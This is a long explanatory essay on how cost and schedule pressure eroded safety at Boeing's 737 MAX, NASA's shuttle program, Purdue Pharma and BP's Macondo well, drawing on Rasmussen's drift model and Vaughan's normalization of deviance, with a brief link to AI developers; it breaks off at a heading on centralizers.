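# How revenue and cost pressure weakened safety in aviation, pharmaceuticals and energy, and what this suggests about AI developers

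## What does it mean for financial pressure to weaken safety?

Financial pressure weakens safety when the need to save money, meet a deadline or raise sales changes decisions meant to protect people. Investigators have documented this in detail in aviation, pharmaceuticals and energy.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which was faster and cheaper. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), this also spared airlines costly simulator training.

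In April 2010, gas from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The work was behind schedule and over budget, and several choices in the final days saved time but added risk.

Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and its sales staff told doctors that the drug carried less risk of addiction than other opioids. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal crime over that marketing, and in 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further federal crimes.

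Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the conditions that came before such disasters. Whether they are right depends partly on how financial pressure affects safety decisions.

### Why safety work is easy to cut

A firm that drops a safety check saves money at once and can see the saving in its accounts. Keeping the check may prevent accidents, but nobody can observe an accident that did not happen. Dekker calls this a feedback imbalance in *Why we need new accident models*. An early arrival is easy to measure, but it is very hard to measure how much safety the crew gave up to achieve it, and if the plane landed, their decision looks safe.

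Suppose a check costs $10,000, and skipping it once adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident costing $2 billion. The expected loss from each skipped check is $20,000, twice the saving. But if a firm skips the check a thousand times, it saves $10 million, and there is a 99 percent chance that this causes no accident. Its managers' experience will therefore probably make skipping the check seem worthwhile, even though it isn't.

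The imbalance is worst in process safety, which means preventing rare, severe accidents such as blowouts and explosions rather than everyday injuries to workers. On an oil rig, process safety includes testing the cement that holds back gas at the bottom of the well, but not fixing a loose handrail. A manager who neglects handrails will see injuries within months, while one who neglects cement tests may go years without an accident.

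People who cannot directly measure what they care about often use a proxy, a number that is easier to measure. The injury rate, for instance, often stands in for safety as a whole. A proxy can mislead badly even when the people using it mean well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that used the past cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers were explicitly worried about bias.

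### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The feedback imbalance explains why a manager might cut one check, but not why a whole organization would keep making such cuts. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism for that, and most later writing on the subject borrows from it.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that goals and rules never fully determine how people do their jobs, so people try small variations, which he likens to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. These variations take place within three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the firm cannot cover its costs. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not carry on. The boundary of functionally acceptable performance is the safety limit, and an accident may follow if crossing it is irreversible.

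Rasmussen thought two pressures were likely to move work steadily toward the safety limit. Management supplies a "cost gradient" that pushes work away from economic failure, and staff discover an "effort gradient" that leads away from overload. A mechanic who finds a quicker way to do a job, for example, pleases his manager and saves himself effort. Without these pressures, random variations would keep work around the middle of the space between these limits. Little pushes work back from the safety limit. Money trouble appears in the monthly accounts and overwork appears in tired people, but there is usually no sign of the safety limit until someone has crossed it. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could push back, but only for as long as somebody kept them going.

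Production pressure is the cost gradient as staff experience it, meaning pressure to deliver on time and within budget that is strong enough to affect decisions about safety. A ferry company that allows too little time in port puts its crew under production pressure. Such pressure was one factor in Rasmussen's main example, the 1987 capsizing of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people. Different parts of the business had made separate decisions about truck loads, passenger numbers, the timetable and the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route. Each was trying to keep its own costs down, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

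The ferry also illustrates the least obvious part of the model. Hazardous industries use several layers of defence so that no single slip is fatal. When one layer lapses, nothing visible happens, so nobody repairs it. The danger of one person's shortcut then depends on the shortcuts other people have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen expected the layers to decay together under steady cost pressure, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggered an accident.

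Outside overseers should push for safety when companies don't, but they have commercial worries too. In the tanker and ferry accidents that Rasmussen reviewed, shipowners influenced the classification societies (the bodies that set and check technical standards for ships), and the two did not adequately inform legislators. Such influence can end in regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the interests or adopts the outlook of those it oversees. Regulators and manufacturers are closer from the start under delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing's did for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

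The model is limited because it is a diagram without units and because Rasmussen supports it with reports on disasters (Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl), which leave out firms that felt the same pressure and stayed safe. Chernobyl also doesn't fit well with his description of an "aggressive, competitive environment," since a Soviet state power station had almost no competitors. It did have production targets, though, and perhaps a quota or a tight budget can have the same effect as a profit motive.

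### Managers who calculate

The people in Rasmussen's model do not know how close they are to the edge, but a more popular explanation of corporate disasters assumes that they do. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes this as the "amoral calculator" account, a term from Robert Kagan and John Scholz. It holds that managers under competitive pressure break a rule when G > pF, where G is the gain, F is the penalty and p is the chance of having to pay it. On this account, the remedy is to raise the fine or the odds of detection until pF exceeds G.

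Real cases support this account. Executives in the American heavy electrical equipment industry admitted that they had known at the time that their price-fixing was illegal. Ford's documents on the Pinto, a small car with a fuel tank prone to rupture, compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost without one. Vaughan adds that quantitative studies have consistently linked economic strain to corporate lawbreaking. This fits the account, although such studies cannot show what anyone was thinking.

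The idea that misconduct follows from weighing costs and benefits does less well as a general theory. The criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found such careful weighing in only two. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (2007) tested a version of the model on a sample of US managers. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on the likelihood of misconduct, but the managers' ethical view of the act did. Neither result is decisive for profit-seeking firms. Grabosky did not study companies, and Vaughan warns that studies like the second often spell out costs and benefits that people at work seldom have in front of them. Even the Pinto case is disputed. The Society Pages, a sociology website, summarizes a rereading in which Ford treated ruptured tanks as an acceptable risk under long-standing industry norms.

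### People who drift

The rival explanation is drift, a gradual move toward unsafe practice through many small steps, each of which seemed reasonable to the people who took it. Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed, killing all 88 people aboard. The mechanism depended on grease, and in the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval rose to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on flight hours, which at Alaska came to about 2,550 hours.

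The greasing interval grew from 300 hours to 2,550 in steps, such as from 1,000 to 1,200, so nobody had to approve the whole increase at once. People approved the extensions because aircraft were flying without trouble. The airline lengthened the interval between its checks for wear in the same way, and the regulator agreed. Dekker stresses that these extensions broke no rules. The case does not fit this pattern perfectly, however, because the recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing even at the last scheduled interval. Somebody had probably also missed the job or done it badly.

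The best-known case for drift is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets on a cold morning. A presidential commission described managers who had pressed ahead over engineers' objections in order to keep to the schedule. Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the case at first looked to her like the opposite of drift, with "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind."

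Vaughan found a sequence in NASA's documents that repeated for years. A booster would come back with damaged O-rings, and engineers would treat the damage as a sign of danger. They would then analyze it, find a local cause, and classify the risk as acceptable. The next flights would go well, and the decision would become the precedent for accepting slightly worse damage later. She calls this the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed yet.

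NASA was under financial pressure throughout. It had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that the program would largely pay for itself, so it depended on launching often. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more of each day on parachute problems than on the joints, because a booster sank if its parachutes failed, and losing one was expensive. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. "That didn't have serious economic consequences." He wasn't hiding anything, but cost had determined which problems he considered serious before he began to weigh them.

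The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, recommended against flying in the cold. They had divided up their charts and faxed them without checking them together, because a decision was needed before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. NASA managers found errors and attacked the analysis. Thiokol's managers then left the line for a private discussion and came back recommending launch. Vaughan concludes that the disaster was a mistake and that no one broke NASA's rules. One can accept all her facts and still think that people who put the crew first would have stopped when the engineers closest to the seals said no. Barkett and colleagues observe that the burden of proof had shifted to those urging caution, who now had to show that the launch was unsafe.

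The drift account gained support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam debris struck its wing. Vaughan relates in *System Effects* that the investigators traced this accident and the Challenger accident to the same organizational causes. Foam strikes had become routine, much as O-ring erosion had before Challenger.

### What evidence separates the two

The distinction matters because a larger fine may stop a calculating manager but will do little about one who sincerely believes the work is safe. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she tested one account against the other by checking whether people had broken the organization's own rules as insiders understood them. The commission had been angry that a NASA manager repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review but did not halt flights,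 and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place.

She also found that the safety specialists had agreed at the time. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the charts that classed the risk as acceptable on earlier flights. The night before the launch, all but one of the contractor's engineers expected further damage to the seals but no catastrophe.

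Other signs point toward calculation. The clearest is a document, written before the decision, that weighs harm against money. Deceiving a regulator or a customer is nearly as strong a sign, since people who think a risk is normal have little reason to hide it. The absence of such evidence is only weak evidence that nobody made this calculation, because careful people avoid putting it in writing and few corporate cases leave a record like the one Vaughan used, over 122,000 pages of NASA documents that a presidential commission had forced into the open. A firm can also contain both kinds of behavior, with engineers who have stopped noticing a hazard and an executive who knows about it and finds their lack of concern useful.

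The three cases differ in how deliberately companies put money ahead of safety. Purdue's guilty pleas make OxyContin the closest to a deliberate choice. On the Deepwater Horizon, people made many hurried decisions, but there is little sign that anyone consciously traded lives for money. At Boeing there is evidence of both gradual drift and deliberate choice. Engineers expanded what MCAS could do in steps, each assessed as acceptable, while the company did not tell pilots about important features of the system.

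## How did cost and schedule targets shape the Boeing 737 MAX?

At the start of 2011, Boeing was planning to replace the 737, a small airliner dating from the 1960s, with a new design. Its European rival Airbus had just launched the A320neo, a version of its own small airliner with new engines expected to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that January that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on the 737 because the business case was hard to make. Seven months later, Boeing launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines.

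*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces this reversal to a phone call that the New York Times had reported. The head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing would lose the business unless it soon offered something similar. In July 2011, American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them neos, and agreed to buy 100 of Boeing's re-engined 737s.

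The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote this account for its chairman, Peter DeFazio, after an 18-month investigation. They blame Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in angry terms, so their judgments deserve some caution. But much of their evidence is Boeing's own emails, slides and test results, which readers can accept while still doubting the staff's view of why people acted as they did.

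Modifying the 737 appealed to Boeing because it cost less than designing a new aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the Teal Group, estimated that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and fitting new engines to the old one about $3 billion. Boeing was also losing money on its newest airliner, the 787, whose production losses had passed $26 billion by early 2015. By contrast, the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. Airlines had ordered more than 3,600 by the time the FAA approved the design in March 2017, so at that rate those orders would earn Boeing $43 billion to $54 billion.

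Some critics trace the trouble back to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, in their view, the company started to put finance before engineering. The economist William Lazonick calculates that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. He suggests that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Boeing could have afforded more safety work, but these totals don't show that any particular test went unfunded.

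### What rules applied to a modified aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and a manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended one. Under the Changed Product Rule, the changed parts and any parts the changes affect must meet current safety rules. The manufacturer can ask for an exception where meeting a current rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the MAX and its predecessor, the 737 NG.

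Boeing argued for one exception on the grounds of cost. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a crew-alerting system, which displays faults on a screen and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 had none, and the MAX had enough new alerts that the current rule on crew alerts would apply. In June 2012, a Boeing employee warned in a presentation that compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and require more pilot training. The slides set out a plan to win an exception by arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, with help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story." The FAA accepted the argument.

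These slides come close to written proof of deliberate calculation, though the rule itself invites manufacturers to weigh cost against safety, and the employees planned to make their argument openly to the regulator. It is more troubling that they settled on the conclusion before working out the costs. Some experts think an alerting system might have reduced the confusion in the two cockpits, where pilots faced several warnings at once, but nobody can know whether it would have saved either flight.

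Experts also disagree about whether an application for a new certificate would have exposed the MAX's faults. People interviewed by a special committee that the US transportation secretary appointed after the crashes said a new certificate would not have produced a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect," because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features and had narrowed the study of how pilots would cope. He was clearly right about the crew-alerting system, at least.

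### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Airlines that already flew the 737 NG wanted to move their pilots to the MAX cheaply. The FAA ranks the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can be as little as reading printed material, to Level E. Boeing wanted Level B, which meant at most 16 hours of computer lessons and no flight simulator time. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that Level B training was a "design objective" of the program.

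Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX in that case. Southwest came to have 200 aircraft on order and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing about $391 million. A $1 million discount was only 7 or 8 percent of the profit that Moody's estimated on each aircraft. The larger risk was probably that other airlines might find the MAX less attractive next to the A320neo if their pilots needed simulator time.

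Boeing set the training target for the MAX first and let it limit the design, whereas engineers normally design a system and then ask what pilots must learn to use it. In 2013, an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which gives pilots a computed speed to compare with the measured one and was already on Boeing's 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the new instrument might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

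In July 2014, Boeing also said in a press release that pilots who already flew the 737 NG would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016, when it estimated that the computer lessons would take about two hours. A month later, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the training. Their chief wrote in March 2017 that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. That December, he boasted that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

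### How MCAS worked and why it changed

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the 737 NG, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines higher and further forward on the wings. In some conditions, this made the nose more likely to pitch up. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall, or lose lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the pitch-up.

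MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures it. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilots. But MCAS used only one of the two sensors. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS could reset and push it down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018. The FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the MAX lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

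In March 2016, when the MAX was already making test flights, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Boeing made the change so that the MAX's behavior near a stall would meet the FAA's requirements. But aircraft fly slowly just after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover, so a false sensor reading could now do more harm. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

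Teal, one of the managers who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had struggled with it in a simulator. He had relied on the engineers' advice, although none of them reported to him. In Rasmussen's ferry example, too, each person knew about only part of the danger.

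### Why Boeing relied on one sensor

Boeing expected trained pilots to recognize and correct a false MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor, and FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a problem within four seconds. That expectation helps to explain why one sensor seemed sufficient and why Boeing did not class MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

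In November 2012, Boeing gained reason to doubt the assumption when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic." Engineers included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

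Several people at Boeing noticed the danger. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another engineer raised the same concern, and Boeing's test pilots discounted it. When somebody asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Something close to this happened on both flights that crashed.

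None of the committee's listed findings links the use of a single sensor to cost savings. In the emails, engineers seem to be reassuring one another about a risk they believed was small, which fits a gradual drift into accepting risk better than a deliberate decision to save money at the expense of safety.

### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

The evidence that Boeing employees acted deliberately is much stronger here. In June 2013, they agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact." Another internal record mentions cost. A Boeing engineer whose job was to represent the FAA's interests agreed to the plan.

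On March 30, 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Prosecutors later charged the pilot with fraud over what he had told the FAA, and a jury acquitted him.

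In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for the omission remained valid and that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge or skills, or flight safety. It asked the FAA to require only Level A training on MCAS. Perhaps some people at Boeing believed that pilots had no use for the information, since they expected crews to treat a false activation like any other runaway stabilizer. But the 2013 minutes show that the company had another reason for saying little about MCAS.

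### Pressure on the schedule

The MAX's managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the first time workers powered up the aircraft and to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called the clock an "excitement generator," though he acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. Boeing later gave Teal stock options for keeping to the schedule. The clock and stock options show that Boeing tracked and rewarded progress on the schedule, but they don't prove that anyone skipped safety work.

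The cuts in testing are more direct evidence. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing saved money in 2012 by cutting 2,000 hours of avionics regression testing, in which engineers check that changes to an aircraft's electronics have not broken something that worked before. To save more, it considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of engineering simulator time. It is hard to judge how serious the cut to regression testing was without knowing how many hours remained. It's also unclear whether engineers would have spent any of the lost hours on MCAS.

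By 2018, the pressure had reached the factory. That June, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the general manager that the schedule was harming quality and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the military would have halted production over such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The quotation relies on Pierson's account. Boeing continued to raise production and rehired retired workers to keep the line moving.

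Pierson's warning does not explain the crashes, because he was worried about how workers were assembling aircraft and MCAS was a design fault. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air flight had not come from the Renton line either. A mechanic in Indonesia had fitted it, a refurbished part, the day before. The warning is still good evidence that production pressure at Boeing was strong enough to worry an experienced supervisor. His fears about assembly look better founded since January 2024, when a door plug blew out of a newer MAX in flight.

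### How Boeing's employees checked the MAX for the FAA

Under delegated certification, Boeing's own staff were responsible for much of the checking that should have caught these problems. The FAA has delegated such work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do so too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. The FAA was supposed to review novel and safety-critical items itself.

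In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to supervise some 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to do the delegated work.

Boeing, which paid these representatives' salaries, surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification work. Of those who responded, 39 percent reported "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee's staff acknowledge that not every such failure to tell the FAA broke a rule.

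The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) supports the staff's findings on this point. The FAA had set up the review panel, which included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the panel also found "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's conclusion that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the MAX, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system.

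The panel's findings help show how the safeguards failed together. The FAA could keep review of the dangerous items for itself only if it knew which items were dangerous, but Boeing had chosen to present MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. The FAA had too few people to discover otherwise. The panel also found, in a passage the committee's staff quote, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. That process worked for separate changes, but it did not adequately cover how changes add up or how pilots would deal with them.

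The committee's staff go further and attribute the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. They cite two cases, the rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56 percent of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The survey came after both crashes, which may have affected the answers.

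Regulatory capture seems a fair description of the rudder and lightning cases, although managers are sometimes right to overrule overcautious specialists. It describes MCAS less well. There is little sign that FAA engineers objected to MCAS before the first crash and were overruled, because they did not know enough about it to object. Delegation and thin staffing had left the FAA dependent on what Boeing chose to tell it.

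### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

About a week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each sent pilots a notice about false sensor readings. Neither notice mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had named it in a draft before deleting the reference. Boeing did not describe the system to airlines until November 10, 2018, after they had asked about it.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which may have seemed reasonable because the estimate covered decades and the repair would take months. But if the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two years, or about a one-in-five chance of a crash in any six months. The actual risk was probably lower at the time, because airlines had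 received only a small part of the aircraft they had ordered. Even so, it was high compared with the record of US airlines, which had lost just one passenger between 2010 and 2018.

The FAA repeatedly said between the crashes that it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year after the estimate that he was not familiar with its details. On March 1, 2019, the FAA warned Boeing that the revised software might require more than the Level A training Boeing had asked for. Nine days later, the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

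### What Boeing and the FAA replied

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the FAA's rules. An internal FAA review of MCAS, drafted in February 2019, found no violations, though the reviewers implied that some assumptions about how fast pilots react had been faulty. The FAA never finished the review and said the second crash had superseded it. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, conceded to Congress in May 2019 that MCAS should have been classified as safety-critical.

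Boeing conceded more through its actions than in its statements. It redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. In January 2020, it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, after spending years trying to avoid that training.

The claim that the 737 MAX complied with the rules is probably mostly correct, but it is a weak defense of Boeing and the FAA. The managers who launched Challenger had also followed their rules. DeFazio's staff argue that if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months, the rules are inadequate.

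### Money or a mistaken belief about pilots?

In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), DeFazio blamed pressure "to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street." There is written evidence that cost, schedule or training concerns lay behind Boeing's exception on crew alerts, its refusal of synthetic airspeed and its description of MCAS as part of Speed Trim. But the single sensor and the missing failure analysis are better explained by a mistaken belief that pilots would cope.

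Boeing was not alone in this belief, since the four-second figure came from FAA guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board noted in September 2019 that better ways of testing how pilots respond to failures were still not common or required in certification. A manufacturer under no financial pressure could have made the same mistake. Boeing also put safety ahead of its schedule at times. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it suspended all MAX flights because a supplier might have sent it defective engine parts.

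Indonesian investigators, whose report on the Lion Air crash the committee's staff cite, also found problems unrelated to Boeing's targets. The mechanic who fitted the refurbished sensor supplied photographs as proof of the work, but they showed a different aircraft. MCAS had also activated on the previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, which saved the aircraft. The captain of that flight logged several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

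Boeing's belief had some basis, since the crew on that flight did recover. But it took an extra pilot to diagnose the fault, and the next crew lost control despite having more than 9,300 hours on 737s between them. Poor maintenance at Lion Air cannot explain both crashes, because the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical faults before its last flight.

Boeing's silence about a faulty cockpit alert fits neither explanation well. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, which it blamed on its software supplier. It decided to put off the repair until 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. Elwell said that safety regulations did not require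 the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design. Boeing can hardly have believed that the alert was working, and there is no sign that it saved much money by staying silent. Perhaps its employees had grown used to telling outsiders as little as possible.

Money seems to have mattered most by helping the mistaken belief about pilots survive. The 2012 simulator test contradicted the belief, and engineers questioned it in 2015 and 2016. A serious response might have meant a second sensor, a new alert or more training, any of which would have put the schedule or the Level B target at risk. People therefore had a strong reason to believe the reassuring answer, which was enough for the mistake to persist without anyone deciding that lives were worth less than the target.

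By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the $391 million it could have owed Southwest if the MAX had required simulator training. Managers who took the risk of a crash seriously would probably have chosen to pay for the training on financial grounds alone.

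## Did saving time and money cause the Deepwater Horizon blowout?

Boeing's targets shaped the 737 MAX over several years, while most of the disputed decisions on the Deepwater Horizon came within nine days. In April 2010, BP was finishing Macondo, an exploratory well about 50 miles off Louisiana. It had leased the rig from the drilling contractor Transocean, whose crew ran it, and had hired Halliburton to cement the well.

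The most detailed account of those days is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). A team led by the lawyer Fred Bartlit wrote it for the National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up after the spill. The team interviewed rig workers and engineers and read BP's internal emails. Halliburton refused to give them its management documents, so BP's decisions are easier to follow than Halliburton's.

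### How engineers keep a deepwater well under control

Oil and gas in deep rock are under great pressure and will rush up any hole that reaches them unless something holds them back. During drilling, the crew fills the hole with drilling mud, a heavy fluid whose weight keeps the oil and gas in the rock. If the mud is too light, oil or gas enters the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. At the bottom of the Macondo well, the range of safe mud weights was very narrow.

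BP eventually replaced the top 8,367 feet of mud in the Macondo well with seawater, which left the fluid in the well too light to hold back the oil and gas. The mud weighed 14 pounds per gallon, and seawater weighs about 8.6. The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is about 0.052 × density × height, with density in pounds per gallon and height in feet, so the replacement lowered the pressure by 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi.

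Other barriers then have to hold back the oil and gas. Crews line the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pump cement down it. The cement flows out at the bottom and rises into the gap between the pipe and the rock. Devices called centralizers keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that the cement spreads evenly around it.

Crews check the seal with a negative pressure test, in which they reduce the weight of the fluid in the well and watch the gauges. If the pressure rises or fluid flows out, the well is leaking. The last defense is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor. Its blind shear ram can cut the drill pipe and close the well, but the crew has to notice oil or gas entering the well before gas gets past the preventer.

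### A late and expensive well

BP paid Transocean about $533,000 a day for the rig, the largest single expense on the Macondo well. BP had planned to spend $96 million on the well and had spent more than $142 million by the time of the blowout. The work was at least 38 days late, and BP had asked its partners for more money three times. Macondo ranked in the worst 10 percent of comparable wells for both cost and drilling speed.

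BP's staff recorded about 10,000 cost items, down to a $15 cargo box, and compared the time each task took with the fastest time on record. In 2009, a supervisor praised John Guide, who managed the rig's operations from shore, for having "championed the every dollar counts culture." The team also kept a register of risks to the well, but it covered only their effects on time and cost, not on safety.

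This seems likely to have created production pressure, yet almost all of BP's well site leaders, its managers on the rig, told investigators that they had felt no more hurried than usual. Saying otherwise might have exposed them and BP to blame. Staff who always work under time pressure may also not notice it.

### Choosing the casing

On April 4, mud began draining into the rock near the bottom of the well. BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet, 1,290 feet short of the planned depth. It had already found oil and gas and now planned a "temporary abandonment," sealing the well so that the expensive rig could leave and BP could return later to produce the oil.

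BP chose to line the well with a "long string," a single run of casing from the sea floor to the bottom. The alternative was a liner, a shorter pipe that hangs from the casing already in place, with more pipe added above it later. In Oil & Gas Journal's *BP's investigation finds series of failures in Macondo blowout*, a Transocean spokesman called the long string a cost-saving choice that left fewer barriers to gas.

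Transocean had its own reputation to protect, and the case against the long string is weaker than its spokesman implied. BP's original plan had included a long string, and the choice went through BP's formal process for reviewing changes, unlike most of the decisions that followed. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by a committee of the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, concluded from photographs of the recovered equipment that the oil and gas had come up the inside of the casing, while the liner's extra barriers would mainly have protected the space outside it.

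The long string may have mattered more through its effect on the cement. BP's engineers had to redesign the cement job so that they could use the long string without cracking the fragile rock. They chose a small volume of cement, which Halliburton would lighten with gas bubbles and pump slowly. Each choice protected the rock but made a good seal less likely.

### The centralizers

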